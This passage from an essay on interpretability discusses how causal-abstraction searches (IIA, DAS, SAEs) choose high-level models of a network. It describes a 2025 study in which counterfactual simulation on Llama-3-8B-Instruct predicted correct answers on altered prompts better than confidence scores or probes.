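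Changing the score can even change what the variables mean. Suppose a network solves the equality task except that it treats one unequal pair of objects as equal. Algorithm A fits it almost perfectly. A variant with that mistake built into L fits it exactly, so a search for the highest IIA picks the variant. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we then can't say the network misrepresents the pair, because under the variant L has the value it should have. To describe the network as making a mistake, we have to prefer A, which is simpler but slightly less accurate.

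Varying the assumptions also has limits. Five options for each of the four choices in the table would require 625 searches, and a researcher who reports only the most appealing result adds another hidden choice. More fundamentally, people can only vary the assumptions they have noticed. All 625 searches might use the same recorded layer, the same task and the same standard for a correct answer.

### Agreement between searches

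If two searches with unrelated assumptions find the same variable, it is less likely to be an artefact of either search. As a small example, Li and colleagues trained two classifiers for GPT-2 that agreed, even though only one used human labels.

The evidence would be more convincing if a factor learned without supervision, a subspace found by DAS and a formula from an exhaustive search all had the same effects in one network. Even then, the methods might share a bias. DAS and SAEs both look for linear directions, so both could miss a variable that the network encodes in another way. Several language models might also give matching explanations just because they have memorised the same ones.

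It can also be unclear whether two searches agree. One might return L and R, and the other L and E. Each result can be translated into the other, so both searches have found the same information, but the results imply different answers about whether L affects the output. Finding the same information therefore doesn't settle which interventions the high-level model should describe.

### Predicting answers to new kinds of input

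A high-level model can also be useful beyond the score used to select it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a known mechanism helps predict when a language model will answer correctly. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks: indirect object identification, the price check from the Alpaca study, facts from RAVEL, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and an instruction-following task called UnlearnHP.

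For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier research and used DAS to locate its variables on ordinary prompts. They then changed the prompts in two ways that should not change how the task is solved, such as adding typos or replacing dollars with Turkish lira. Llama's accuracy fell in all ten cases, by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether Llama still uses the known mechanism on a new prompt:

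1. Run Llama on the new prompt, and record its answer and the activations in the variable's subspace.
2. Work out what value the variable should have if the mechanism produced that answer.
3. Copy the recorded subspace into runs on k ordinary prompts that Llama answers correctly.
4. Count how often the output matches the high-level model's prediction.

With x for the new prompt, b₁ to b_k for the ordinary ones, B for the subspace and v for the value from step 2, the score is

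score(x) = (number of prompts bᵢ for which N(bᵢ; B ← B(x)) and A(bᵢ; V ← v) have the same output) ÷ k.

For example, suppose a new sentence contains two names from another language, and Llama answers with the one that comes first. The variable should then have the value "first". If we copy the contents of the variable's subspace from this sentence into ten ordinary ones, Llama should give the first name in each. If it does so nine times, the score is 0.9, and the original answer is probably right. A low score suggests that Llama reached its answer in some other way. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

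Huang and colleagues compared it with Llama's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows six of the ten cases. The last three columns give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence, the table uses the best of four versions of the measure.

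| Task and change | Llama's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
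| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten cases and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. It had no such consistent advantage on ordinary prompts. For the price check, the probe scored 0.955 on ordinary prompts and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. The probe had evidently relied on something that happened to correlate with correct answers when prices were in dollars.

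This is the strongest reply to the objection, because the changed prompts were not used to find the variables. If the variables were only a convenient way to describe the original data, there would be little reason to expect them to predict Llama's mistakes in lira. A high-level model can help even when it is incomplete. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including algebra and law, but the high-level model describes only how Llama handles the multiple-choice format.

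Prediction also gives researchers a way to choose between alignments with similar IIA. IIA and predictive success generally rose together until IIA was close to 100%. Some early-layer representations had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that Llama computes these easily whether or not its final answer is right, and they would prefer the representation that predicts better. That makes sense for anticipating errors, but the early representation may be just as much a part of the mechanism.

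The experiment answers only part of the objection. People proposed all the high-level models, and the search for their locations assumed linear encoding. For prices, the score of 0.856 also depended on a rule for extracting the answer from Llama's text. A version that only compared the first few output tokens scored 0.624, no better than confidence.

Above all, Huang and colleagues compared causal features with other features, not rival causal models of the same task. One could test the choice of variables directly by running counterfactual simulation with the ordinary carry and with the absurd carry worth 3, then comparing how well each predicts Llama's mistakes on unfamiliar addition problems. If both predicted the mistakes equally well, the result would give no reason to prefer the ordinary carry.

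The researchers also decided which changes were irrelevant to the task. It is easy to agree that a price in lira calls for the same comparison as a price in dollars, but harder to say what counts as the same task for a network whose method nobody understands. Goodman's problem arises again in deciding which tasks are the same.

Researchers can use a variable to make predictions without naming it, because they need only the learned formulas. For example, laboratory measurements can show which of a protein-folding network's predicted structures are right. Researchers could then test whether an unnamed variable predicts the network's errors on unfamiliar protein families, although they would still have to choose the families.
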